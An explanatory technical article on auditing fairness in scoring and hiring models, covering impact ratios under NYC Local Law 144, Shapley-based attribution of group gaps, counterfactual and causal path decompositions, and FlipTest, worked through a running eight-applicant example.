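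The rule thus handles scores by setting a threshold at the median. If the eight loan applicants are treated as job candidates, the median is 67.5 and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 1, meaning equal rates. But an employer who interviewed everyone scoring above 55 would select group B at two-thirds the rate of group A.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, a critique from the AI governance company Holistic AI, report that an earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, and that the DCWP withdrew it in favour of the median. They show that both measures can miss the same disparity. In one example, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, with standard deviations of 2 and 18. The ratio of averages and the ratio at the median are both exactly 1, but at a cut-off of 60, about 29 per cent of the widely spread group passes and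 practically nobody in the other group does.

They also examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, using data on 77,460 candidates. The company selected everyone who scored above 50 out of 100, so its real threshold was known. Across the ten models and two attributes (gender and ethnicity), they found four cases in which using the median as the threshold put some group's selection-rate ratio on one side of the four-fifths line and using the real threshold put it on the other.

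| Model | Group | Ratio of average scores | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The first case is nearly a tie, and in the second, using the median produced a warning that the real threshold did not justify. The median rule clearly failed in the last two. The ratio of average scores stayed above 0.8 in all four cases, so the DCWP was right to abandon that ratio.

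Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the impact ratio over every possible share of rejected candidates, much as Becker and colleagues average rate differences. This average can hide a failure, because milder ratios at other thresholds dilute the ratio at the real one. In Filippi and colleagues' own results, the averaged ratio for the two clear failures was 0.83 and 0.84, so both would also have passed. Their second proposal, the share of thresholds at which the ratio reaches 0.8, did flag both, at 0.65 and 0.66, but they found that it flags more often in general. They accept that an auditor who knows the real threshold should use it, and otherwise recommend computing several measures.

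The law sets no minimum for any of these ratios, although auditors can use the four-fifths rule. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), a practitioners' account, says the impact ratio works when the true outcomes are unknown but is limited and misleading as the only test of fairness, because equal rates do not show that a model assesses qualifications accurately. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would report the ratio at the median even if recruiters interviewed only the top tenth of candidates.

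## Attributing gaps in selection and error rates to input features

Ghosh and colleagues mark demographic parity, conditional statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds "no" for feature-level explanation as well as for continuous output. Averaging over thresholds, as Becker and colleagues do, deals with the second problem only. The auditor still has a gap and no indication of which input produces it. Four difficulties stand in the way of dividing such a gap among features:

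- **Decisions are not scores.** Scores of 54 and 56 differ by 2 points, so their attributions also differ by 2 points in total. At a threshold of 55, however, one applicant gets the loan and the other does not.
- **Missing labels.** To compute Shapley values, software replaces some of a person's features with someone else's. Nobody knows whether the resulting hypothetical applicant would have repaid, and error rates depend on repayment.
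- **Unrealistic inputs.** Some of these hypothetical applicants resemble nobody in the data.
- **Repetition.** Each threshold and each pair of groups may need its own calculation.

FairCanary raises the objections about labels and unrealistic inputs against the conventional metrics. It raises the objection about pairs of groups only against an earlier method for explaining the Wasserstein distance, a metric in the one family marked "yes".

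### Signing the output by group

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, had already proposed a method that overcomes most of these difficulties. Shapley values explain one person's output at a time, so the method first rewrites the gap between groups as an average over individuals. Let f(x) be the model's output for a person with features x, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two groups' shares of the population. The method gives each output a plus sign in group A and a minus sign in group B, and divides it by the group's share:

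$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,f(x)/p_A & \text{for a member of group A}\\[2pt] -f(x)/p_B & \text{for a member of group B}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by the share makes the groups count equally even if one is much larger. The average of g over the whole population is

$$p_A\cdot\frac{E[f\mid A]}{p_A}-p_B\cdot\frac{E[f\mid B]}{p_B}=E[f\mid A]-E[f\mid B].$$

The value function v(S) is then the same as for an ordinary score, with g in place of the score. The person's real group determines the sign and the weight, even when the protected attribute is an input and the splicing changes it.

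By efficiency, one person's amounts add up to v with all features known minus v with none known. With no features known, everyone has the same expected output, so the plus and minus signs cancel across the population and the baseline is zero. If $\Phi_i$ is the average amount for feature i, it follows that

$$\sum_i\Phi_i=E[f\mid A]-E[f\mid B].$$

This is the method's sum rule. The amounts account for the whole gap, with nothing left over.

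For each person, the sign and weight form a constant that multiplies the ordinary Shapley values. Applicant B1's score had Shapley values of −23.75 for x1 and −10 for x2. Group B makes up half of the applicants, so the constant for its members is −2 and B1's values become 47.5 and 20. They are positive because a low score in group B widens the gap in favour of group A. Averaged over all eight applicants, x1 receives 7.5 and x2 receives 0, which sum to the 7.5-point gap in mean score.

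Begley and colleagues take f to be a probability, so their sum is a gap in average probabilities. They describe this gap as the expected demographic parity difference for a model that makes decisions at random, where a person with f = 0.7 has a 70% chance of approval. A lender with a threshold does not decide this way, but the derivation doesn't require f to be a probability. An auditor can set f to 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, which makes the sum the gap in selection rates. This removes the mismatch between scores and decisions, because the calculation no longer starts from attributions of the score.

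### The eight applicants at two thresholds

The table shows the expected selection rates when the calculation uses applicants' own values for some features and draws values for the others from all eight applicants.

| Features known | Threshold 55: A | B | Gap | Threshold 70: A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0.719 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
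| x2 only | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.031 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Both | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

At 55, x1 adds 0.219 to the selection-rate gap and x2 adds 0.031, whichever comes first, for a total of 0.25.

At a threshold of 70, the order of the features matters. If x1 comes first, it adds 0.188 and x2 then subtracts 0.188. If x2 comes first, neither feature adds anything. Averaging the two orders gives +0.094 for x1 and −0.094 for x2, which sum to zero because there is no gap at 70. The order matters because of B3, who scores 75 with x2 = 3 but would score exactly 70, and miss the threshold, with group A's value of 2.

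The attribution is exact at both thresholds, but it differs between them. Feature x2 slightly favours group A at 55 and favours group B at 70, although it contributes nothing to the gap in mean scores. It is the reason group B reaches parity at 70, but an auditor who reported only the mean-score attribution would conclude that it is irrelevant.

The two kinds of attribution are nevertheless related, because a score is the sum, over all thresholds, of the decisions it leads to. A person whose score rises by one point also clears the thresholds within that additional point. Shapley values are additive, so the attribution of the mean-score gap is the sum of the attributions of the signed selection-rate gaps over all thresholds. For x2, the positive and negative amounts at different thresholds happen to cancel.

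Begley and colleagues found similar cancellation on real data, using a neural network trained on the Adult income dataset. Marital status contributed more to the model's accuracy than any other feature, and it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. The researchers then used an existing fairness algorithm to train a correction, which they added to the network's output. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still widened the gap, but sex and relationship status (which includes categories such as "husband") offset them almost perfectly. The small gap alone would not have revealed that the model now relied on sex to achieve parity, which matters wherever the law forbids using sex as an input.

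### What error rates assume about labels

Demographic parity and conditional statistical parity do not use outcome labels, so the objection about missing labels cannot apply to them. For equal opportunity, Begley and colleagues replace each group's share of the population with its share of the people who have label 1, and average over those people only. Equalized odds also requires the same calculation for label 0. Conditional statistical parity uses shares and averages among people with the same value of the legitimate factor, so each value gets its own attribution.

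| Gap explained | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate at 55, label 1 | 0.479 | 0.021 | 0.500 |
| Selection rate at 55, label 0 | −0.531 | 0.031 | −0.500 |
| Selection rate at 70, applicants with x1 of 3 or more | −0.073 | −0.260 | −0.333 |

Conditioning on a legitimate factor does not remove it from the explanation. In the last row, x1 still receives −0.073 because applicants in the high band differ in x1.

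The calculation requires only a model score for each hypothetical applicant. Real applicants' labels determine whose attributions enter the average. The sum is therefore correct whatever the hypothetical applicants would have done. But the division among features does treat them as if they kept the original person's label, as Ghosh and colleagues object. For example, applicant A2, with x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, repaid. Replacing A2's x1 with 1 gives the same features as A1, who defaulted, yet the result still counts towards the attribution for people who repaid.

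Keeping the label fixed is harmless if an auditor wants to know how the model's treatment of actual repayers depends on their inputs, since the repayers are real people and only the inputs to the model change. But the calculation cannot show how the gap would change if applicants had different incomes or debts. The assumption is wrong in that case, because a change in income could also change who repays.

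The problem of unrealistic inputs arises whenever software combines two people's features, whether to explain a rate gap or an individual score. FairCanary reuses explanations of individual predictions, so it has the same weakness when those explanations use Shapley values computed this way. Begley and colleagues note that their method would also work with conditional Shapley values, which avoid implausible combinations.

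### Repeating the calculation

Pairs of groups turn out to need no extra work. Because the sign and weight merely multiply each person's Shapley values, the attribution of a gap simplifies to

$$\Phi_i=E[\phi_i\mid A]-E[\phi_i\mid B],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the ordinary Shapley value of feature i for one person's decision. An auditor with five ethnic groups can compute each person's values once, average them within each group, and subtract any average from any other.

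Changing the threshold changes the decisions, and therefore their Shapley values. But much of the computation goes into running the model on spliced inputs, which produces scores that do not depend on the threshold. An auditor who stores these scores can compare them with a new threshold without rerunning the model. This is harder in practice because standard software often returns finished attributions of the score and discards the intermediate results. Integrated gradients do not help here, because small changes in the inputs leave the decision unchanged except at the threshold, where it jumps.

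### Subtracting SHAP values

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article by Scott Lundberg in the SHAP documentation, uses the simplified formula as a method by itself. It computes SHAP values for everyone, averages them by group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it cancels out. With the same model output and background data, the results are identical to those that Begley and colleagues reached in more steps.

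The article applies this method to the log-odds of default, a continuous score, so the amounts attributed to the features add up to the gap in average log-odds. That gap is not the same as the gap in average probabilities or the gap in approval rates. According to the article, the same approach extends to equal opportunity and equalized odds.

The article tests the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers, about half of them women, whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. A model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and the method correctly attributes the gap to reported income. When it under-reports women's late payments instead, the gap reverses and the method attributes it to late payments.

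Errors in the training labels have a different effect. Under-reporting women's defaults produces no gap at first, since none of the four features reveals a borrower's sex. Once the model is given a shopping score that correlates with sex, it uses the score to reproduce the error, and the attribution assigns the resulting gap to that score. The most useful test combines this error, which favours women, with an error in their recorded job history, which harms them. The overall gap is too small to detect, but the attribution shows both effects. Women who do not shop at the brand used for the shopping score still receive worse scores than they should, so an average gap of zero would have hidden harm to individuals.

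These simulations are an easy test because each tree in the model splits on a single feature. Features therefore never interact, and the order in which the calculation adds them cannot affect the result. The attributions also cannot distinguish an error in women's reported income from a real difference in income, as the article acknowledges, because both produce the same inputs to the model.

### Randomising one input at a time

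Attributing group disparities to inputs predates both methods. Datta, Sen and Zick's 2016 paper, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measures an input's influence on any chosen quantity by replacing the input with random values from the population and recording how far the quantity falls. One such quantity is the absolute difference in selection rates between a protected group and everyone else. They preferred this difference to the ratio used in the four-fifths rule because the ratio is unstable when selection rates are low.

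In their example, a moving company hires 20 per cent of female applicants. Randomising the women's recorded gender leaves this figure unchanged, while randomising their weight-lifting ability raises hiring by 20 per cent. Gender correlates strongly with hiring, but the model relies on lifting ability. This distinction can decide a discrimination case, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

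Influences of single inputs need not add up to the gap. For the eight applicants at a threshold of 70, the gap is 0. Randomising x1 leaves it at 0 and randomising x2 changes it to 0.188, so the influences are 0 and −0.188, which do not sum to 0. Datta and colleagues address such cases by measuring the influence of sets of inputs and averaging each input's marginal influence with the Shapley value. Applied to the selection-rate gap, this gives +0.094 for x1 and −0.094 for x2, the same amounts as the method of Begley and colleagues. The main components of an exact attribution were therefore available six years before FairCanary marked demographic parity "no".

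### Joint effects and variance

Shapley values hide joint effects by dividing them among the features involved. In the example at 70, x1 alone would open a gap of 0.188 and x2 alone would open none. With both features the gap is zero, so their joint effect is −0.188. The Shapley calculation gives half of it to each feature. An auditor who sees −0.094 for x2 cannot tell that x2 affects the gap only in combination with x1.

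*How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) separates the joint effects of features from their individual effects. (This is Bishwamittra Ghosh, not the Avijit Ghosh of FairCanary.) Its *fairness influence functions* use the variance of a yes-or-no decision. If a group's selection rate is r, the variance of its decisions is r(1 − r), and dividing by 1 − r gives r. A gap in selection rates is therefore a difference between two scaled variances. Established techniques can split each variance into parts due to single features and parts due to combinations, and subtracting one group's scaled parts from the other's attributes the gap to those features and combinations.

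Their example is a decision tree that grants health insurance based on fitness and income. It approves 69.5 per cent of young applicants and 16.5 per cent of elderly ones, a gap of 53 percentage points. A second tree lowers the income requirement for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55, which nearly closes the gap.

| Source of the gap | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.355 | 0.322 |
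| Income | 0.098 | −0.388 |
| Fitness and income jointly | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Sum of the parts | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Measured gap | 0.53 | 0.001 |

The parts correctly show that fitness still disadvantages the elderly under the second tree and that the new income rule offsets this. They do not sum exactly to the total because the algorithm estimates the variance components by regression.

Using variance has a more serious drawback. Suppose x1 has the same distribution in both groups, while x2 equals 3 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. The gap in selection rates then comes entirely from x2. But x2 does not vary within either group, so it explains none of the variance, and the method assigns the whole gap to x1. Splicing features from the combined population assigns the whole gap to x2 instead, because it compares the two values of x2. Few features differ this cleanly between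 groups, but auditors most want to find the ones that come close.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel also report that earlier methods based on SHAP approximate the measured bias less accurately than theirs. The sum rule is exact for whichever output the Shapley values explain, so the formula is not the cause. The inaccuracy could come from sampling error, or from attributing probabilities while measuring the gap in decisions. An auditor can avoid this mismatch by attributing the decisions themselves.

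### Two-stage Shapley values

A feature's measured contribution to a gap could be due to chance. Lundberg's SHAP article compares gaps with a margin of error. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, derive a formal test for each feature's contribution. Their method applies the Shapley formula twice. It first treats the groups as features and divides a performance measure, such as the true positive rate, between men and women. It then divides each group's amount among the input features.

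They prove that the two groups receive equal amounts exactly when the corresponding fairness criterion holds. With two groups, this follows almost directly from the definition, because the difference between the amounts is the difference between the groups' rates divided by the rate of a random classifier. The second stage is more informative, since it shows how each feature affects each group. If income raises the selection rate of both men and women but raises men's more, reducing its role would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If a feature raises men's selection rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would narrow the gap and help women.

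Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data with four features and a combination of five classifiers. Men received 1.047 and women 0.565, a difference of 0.482. This difference is relative to a random classifier's true positive rate of 0.5, so it corresponds to a gap of 0.241 in the true positive rate. The table shows how the difference divides among the features.

| Feature | Men | Women | Difference | 95% interval, formula | 95% interval, bootstrap |
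|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 | 0.399 to 0.459 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 | 0.251 to 0.312 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 | 0.012 to 0.125 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 | −0.377 to −0.210 |

The formula for the intervals takes about 8 minutes on a supercomputer node with 56 processor cores. The bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on 1,000 resampled versions of the test data, takes about an hour and a half. For education, the bootstrap interval excludes zero and the formula's interval includes it, although the paper states that both methods lead to the same conclusions about significance. An auditor who used the formula would miss a small contribution that the bootstrap detects.

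Marital status narrows the gap here, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it contributes heavily to the gap on the same dataset. The results are compatible because Begley and colleagues explained the gap in predicted outcomes among all men and women, while this table covers only people who actually earn more than $50,000. Their model also had more inputs, including sex and relationship status. A finding that "marital status causes the disparity" therefore makes sense only if it specifies the metric and the model.

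Amri-Jouidel and colleagues infer that removing marital status would widen the gap. A Shapley value can't establish this because it averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. In the running example at 70, x2 has a Shapley value of −0.094, but randomising x2 alone changes the gap by twice as much.

The paper also tries four other rules for dividing the total. One of them, the Equal Surplus value, gives each feature what it achieves alone plus an equal share of the remainder, which makes it much faster to compute when there are many features. Under this rule, education contributes −0.152 instead of 0.067. The change of sign shows that contributions can add up exactly to the gap without being the only possible way to divide it. The paper suggests calling a contribution significant if it is significant under at least three of the five rules.

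After a correction for equalized odds, applied as a check, the difference between men and women fell from 0.482 to 0.047, and no feature's contribution remained significant. The correction also lowered the overall true positive rate from about 0.81 to 0.68, so the model identified fewer high earners.

### Retraining without a feature

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, propose two scores that are simpler but do not add up exactly. To compute the permutation score, they shuffle one feature's values among the people in the data, train a new model, and subtract the original model's bias from the new model's. For the occlusion score, they delete the feature instead of shuffling it. A negative score means that bias falls without the feature, so the feature was harming fairness.

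Both scores work with any measure of bias and any kind of prediction, including continuous ones. In a simulation with 1,000 people and ten features, five features affected the outcome, and two of those five also differed between groups. Both scores were strongly negative for these two features in both a yes-or-no task and a regression task. The scores varied more in the yes-or-no task, which Little and colleagues attribute to the hard boundary between the two decisions.

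Retraining once per feature takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a shortcut for occlusion. It trains 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features. A feature's score is the average bias of the models that lack it minus the average bias of all the models. On the Adult data, the category "husband" had the most negative fairness score, and weekly hours harmed fairness but helped accuracy. On the German credit data, loan duration and credit amount helped accuracy without harming fairness.

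The shortcut attributes part of the gap to each of two interchangeable features, an advantage the paper does not mention. Deleting one of them from a full model changes nothing, but in the small models the other is usually missing too, so deleting one changes the result. Little and colleagues warn that the permutation score can miss the contribution of a feature that correlates with others.

Retraining also means that the scores measure how bias would change if the developer built another model, and the shortcut averages over small models that nobody intends to use. A developer choosing inputs may want this information, but an outside auditor usually has to explain the decisions of a model already in use and may not have the training data. Randomising inputs or computing Shapley values requires only the ability to run the existing model.

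### Rank Graduation Fairness

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, by Atif and Giudici, also removes features and retrains, but it measures disparity in prediction errors instead of decisions. A person's error is the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome label, so a prediction of 0.3 for someone with label 1 has an error of 0.7. The metric therefore requires labels but no threshold.

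The calculation ranks all errors from smallest to largest and draws a curve for each group that shows how its errors accumulate along the ranking, as a share of everyone's total error. The curve for a group with 20 per cent of the total error would end at 0.2, so the method spreads the missing 0.8 evenly along the ranking to make every curve end at 1. It then divides the area between the two groups' curves by a benchmark that reflects how unequal the errors are overall. *Rank Graduation Fairness*, or RGF, is one minus this ratio. In the paper's interpretation, higher values are fairer.

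This interpretation fails when the groups differ in size. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the groups' shares of the sample, and L(t) the curve for everyone's errors together. The paper shows that even if group membership has nothing to do with errors, the expected difference between the two curves is

$$(\pi_A-\pi_B)\,[L(t)-t].$$

The area between L(t) and the straight line t is half the benchmark area. A model with no disparity therefore has an expected RGF of about $1-|\pi_A-\pi_B|/2$, which equals 1 for equal-sized groups but only 0.6 for a 90/10 split.

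The paper's simulation shows this. With 5,000 people split 90 to 10 between two groups that did not differ, four models had RGF values between 0.58 and 0.60. Atif and Giudici then added random noise to the minority's predictions. For logistic regression, this raised the minority's average error from 0.05 to 0.11, yet RGF rose from 0.59 to 0.72 because the minority now accounted for more of the total error, which brought its curve closer to the majority's. They recognise this reversal and recommend a permutation test that subtracts the expected difference before measuring the distance between the curves. The test detected the added noise in all four models and found nothing when no noise was added.

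The method was applied to 446,902 mortgage applications filed in New York State in 2017. Of the applicants, 91 per cent were in the majority racial group and 9 per cent in the minority. Race was not an input to the model. The label records whether the lender refused the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so the error rates measure how well a model predicts lenders' past decisions. A model that reproduced every decision, including discriminatory refusals, would therefore have no errors in either group.

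The test found a significant disparity for all four models. Removing the purpose of the loan had by far the largest effect on RGF.

| Model | RGF, all features | RGF without loan purpose | Test statistic, all features | Test statistic without loan purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.663 | 0.690 | 78.6 | 137.4 |
| Random forest | 0.671 | 0.754 | 19.4 | 40.9 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.657 | 0.670 | 72.7 | 93.6 |
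| Neural network | 0.656 | 0.673 | 70.3 | 90.0 |

Atif and Giudici conclude that removing loan purpose considerably improves fairness, although a significant disparity remains and the models' AUC falls by 0.05 to 0.08. However, the test statistics grow in every model, and more than double for the random forest, which suggests that fairness worsened. With these group sizes, a model with no disparity would have an expected RGF of about 0.59. All four models start above that value, and removing loan purpose moves them further from it. More plausibly, then, the disparity in errors grew when the models lost this feature, and a lender who dropped loan purpose because of the RGF figures would probably have lost accuracy and widened the disparity.

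## Counterfactual fairness on continuous scores and along causal paths

Selection rates and error rates compare the members of one group with the members of another. *Counterfactual fairness* compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a prediction fair to an individual if its distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a person with features x in group g, the condition is

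$$P(S_{g}=s\mid x,g)=P(S_{g'}=s\mid x,g)\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and every group } g',$$

where $S_{g'}$ is the score the person would have received as a member of g′.

The hypothetical person may differ from the real one in more than the recorded group. If discrimination has shortened a woman's employment history, her male counterpart has a longer one. Changing only the entry for sex and rerunning the model would miss this difference. If the model does not use sex as an input, as with the lender's formula, the change would not affect its output.

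### Calculating a counterfactual score

Kusner and colleagues therefore start from a causal model, a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes. Some of these causes are *background variables*, which nobody records, such as talent or luck. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from their features and group.
2. Change the group and leave the background variables as they are.
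3. Recompute every feature that depends on the group, and then the score.

Suppose that, among the eight loan applicants, membership of group B lowers x1 by 1 and changes nothing else. Applicant B2 has x1 = 2, so as a member of group A, B2 would have x1 = 3 and score 20 + 10·3 + 5·2 = 60 instead of 50. The other three members of group B would also gain 10 points. The formula is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though it does not use group membership as an input.

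All 10 points come from x1, because x2 stays the same. If several features changed, the actual and counterfactual applicants would still be two inputs to the same formula, so Shapley values or integrated gradients could divide the difference between their scores exactly, with one applicant as the baseline. The definition therefore allows feature-level explanations, although Ghosh and colleagues give it a "no".

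Leaving the protected attribute out of a model can even create this kind of unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accident rates from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses colour alone therefore overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input fixes this, because the regression can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

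### A test on predicted grades

The condition must hold for every value of s, so it applies to continuous scores without a threshold. Kusner and colleagues' main experiment predicts such a score, the average first-year grade, using data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. In the assumed causal model, earlier grades, the entrance exam score and the first-year grade all depend on race, sex and an unobserved variable called knowledge.

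The researchers generated data from this causal model twice, once with the students' real race or sex and once with a different one, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, the two distributions are the same. When the predictor used all features, the distributions differed for every change of race but not for a change of sex, which has very little effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted causal model. Removing race and sex from the inputs brought the distributions closer together but did not make them equal.

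| Inputs to the model | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Earlier grades and exam score only | 0.894 |
| Parts of grades and exam score that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge only | 0.929 |

The last two models are counterfactually fair by construction, provided that the causal model is right. They are slightly less accurate than the others.

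### Where the "no" for scores comes from

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lack of support for continuous output to metrics that count correct and incorrect decisions, but counterfactual fairness counts neither. The mark fits a common way of reporting counterfactual fairness, as the share of decisions that flip when the group changes. In the running example, the decision flips for one of the four members of group B at a threshold of 55 and for none at 70, although the scores are 10 points too low in both cases.

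Other audits also reduce scores to categories. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) split the ten-point COMPAS scale into scores above 5 and the rest, because their method requires categorical data. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit tool for people without AI expertise that defines counterfactual fairness as receiving the "same results" in the actual and counterfactual worlds and shows every metric as a percentage. Two continuous scores are rarely identical, so a percentage of unchanged results needs a threshold or a tolerance, while an average change in score needs neither.

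### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A model's decisions can differ greatly between groups even if group membership has no causal effect on them. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives the example of a company that hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. In the paper's simulation, the company hires every non-believer and no believers. Yet changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision, so the company passes a test of counterfactual fairness.

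To account for such cases, Zhang and Bareinboim distinguish three kinds of path between group and outcome. A *direct* path runs straight from the group to the outcome. An *indirect* path passes through a *mediator*, a feature the group influences. A *spurious* path runs through a common cause of both, such as education in the hiring example. *Fair Enough?* (2023) illustrates the first two with graduate admissions at Berkeley. Changing an applicant's gender while holding the department fixed measures the direct effect. Letting the choice of department change too adds the indirect effect.

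Let W stand for the mediators, and let $S_{A,W_B}$ be the score someone would receive if the model treated them as a member of A but their mediators kept the values they have in B. The gap in average scores is then

$$E[S\mid A]-E[S\mid B]=\underbrace{E[S_{A,W_B}\mid B]-E[S\mid B]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{E[S_A\mid B]-E[S_{A,W_B}\mid B]}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{E[S\mid A]-E[S_A\mid B]}_{\text{spurious}}.$$

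The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact for any model. Zhang and Bareinboim state the formula for probabilities and note that it also holds for averages, so it can be used for scores. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the version for averages.

In the running example, group B's average score is 60 and group A's is 67.5.

| Effect | Calculation | Points |
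|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 − 60 | 0 |
| Indirect, through x1 | 70 − 60 | 10 |
| Spurious | 67.5 − 70 | −2.5 |
| Gap in average score | 67.5 − 60 | 7.5 |

If group membership had no effect on x1, group B would outscore group A by 2.5 points. Its x1 would average 4, against 3.75 in group A. A common cause, such as where people live, could produce this difference, or it could be chance in a sample of eight.

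Effects along different paths can cancel, as feature contributions can. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the gap was about 0.01, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8. In non-linear models, each effect's size also depends on the order in which one changes the paths, so *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) computes Shapley values for the three effects.

A threshold can enlarge the effect along any of these paths. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49 per cent of women and 51 per cent of men. A model trained on these decisions, with gender as its only input, gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, the company hires all the men and none of the women, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. Plecko and Bareinboim split each path's effect on decisions into the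 part already present in the score and the part that thresholding adds. A regulator could use this split to accept a path's effect on the score as a business necessity but prohibit thresholds that amplify it.

### How a path differs from a feature

A feature is one of the model's inputs, whereas a path is a route that connects group membership and the score. Several paths can pass through the same feature. In the running example, subtracting average Shapley values attributes 7.5 points to x1. The causal decomposition splits this into an indirect effect of 10 and a spurious effect of −2.5, both of which reach the score through x1. A single path can also pass through several features.

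In *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) apply the Shapley formula to paths instead of features. For any set of paths, they let the person's real group influence the features along those paths and a randomly drawn group influence them along all others. The rest of the calculation is the same as for features and gives each path's share of the disparity. The output can be a probability or a decision.

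One of their models predicts whether people will survive for 15 years, using health survey data on 14,704 individuals. It predicts survival more often for white people than for others. Two of the inputs involved are economic status and sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation.

| Path from race to the prediction | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Through economic status | 0.0324 |
| Through economic status, then sedimentation rate | 0.0031 |
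| Through sedimentation rate | 0.0060 |

Ordinary Shapley values assign 0.0318 to economic status and 0.0099 to the sedimentation rate. A variant that considers only orders in which causes precede their effects assigns them 0.0355 and 0.0061. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat the path that runs from economic status through the sedimentation rate. Ordinary Shapley values attribute that path's influence to the sedimentation rate, where it enters the model, while the variant attributes it to economic status, where it begins. A health authority deciding between medical treatment and income support would need to know which method produced the values.

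Pan and colleagues also add up the contributions of all paths that end in the same feature to obtain one contribution per feature. In theory, the path contributions sum exactly to the disparity. On the Adult and COMPAS data, their sum differed from it by 6 to 15 per cent, presumably because the equations linking the features were estimates. For an earlier method based on path-specific effects, the difference was 23 to 66 per cent.

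### FlipTest

Ghosh and colleagues list *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) under counterfactual fairness, although it uses no causal model. *FlipTest* pairs each member of one group with a similar member of the other, choosing pairs that minimize the total distance between their features. It trains a neural network to approximate this matching because an exact matching varies too much from sample to sample. The *flipset* contains everyone whose decision differs from their counterpart's, so the method needs yes-or-no decisions.

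In one test, a hiring model selected nearly equal shares of men (27 per cent) and women (30 per cent). But of 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. The 715 tended to have shorter hair than the average woman. The model had used hair length as a proxy for sex to equalise the hiring rates.

FlipTest also produces a *transparency report*, which averages the difference between flipset members and their counterparts for each feature. It ranks features by the size of this average difference and, separately, by how consistently the difference points in one direction. The women who benefited from the hiring model had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts', and the disadvantaged women had 1.3 standard deviations less work experience. In a test on Chicago police data, the researchers deliberately made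 a model rely too heavily on drug arrests, and the report correctly ranked drug arrests first.

These rankings only weakly contradict the "no" for explanations, because the report measures how much the features differ, not how much each one affects the model. A feature that the model ignores could rank first if it differs greatly between the paired people. Black and colleagues therefore treat the report as a starting point and recommend following it up with a causal method such as that of Datta and colleagues.

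The pairs contain enough information for a stronger explanation. For the eight applicants, the best match pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and so on. At a threshold of 70 the flipset is empty and there is no report, but the pairs still have score differences of 10, 10, 5 and 5. These average 7.5, which is the gap in mean scores. Splitting each score difference between the features x1 and x2 attributes an average of 7.5 to x1 and 0 to x2. Pairing people by score rank instead of by features leads to a related method for explaining distances between score distributions.

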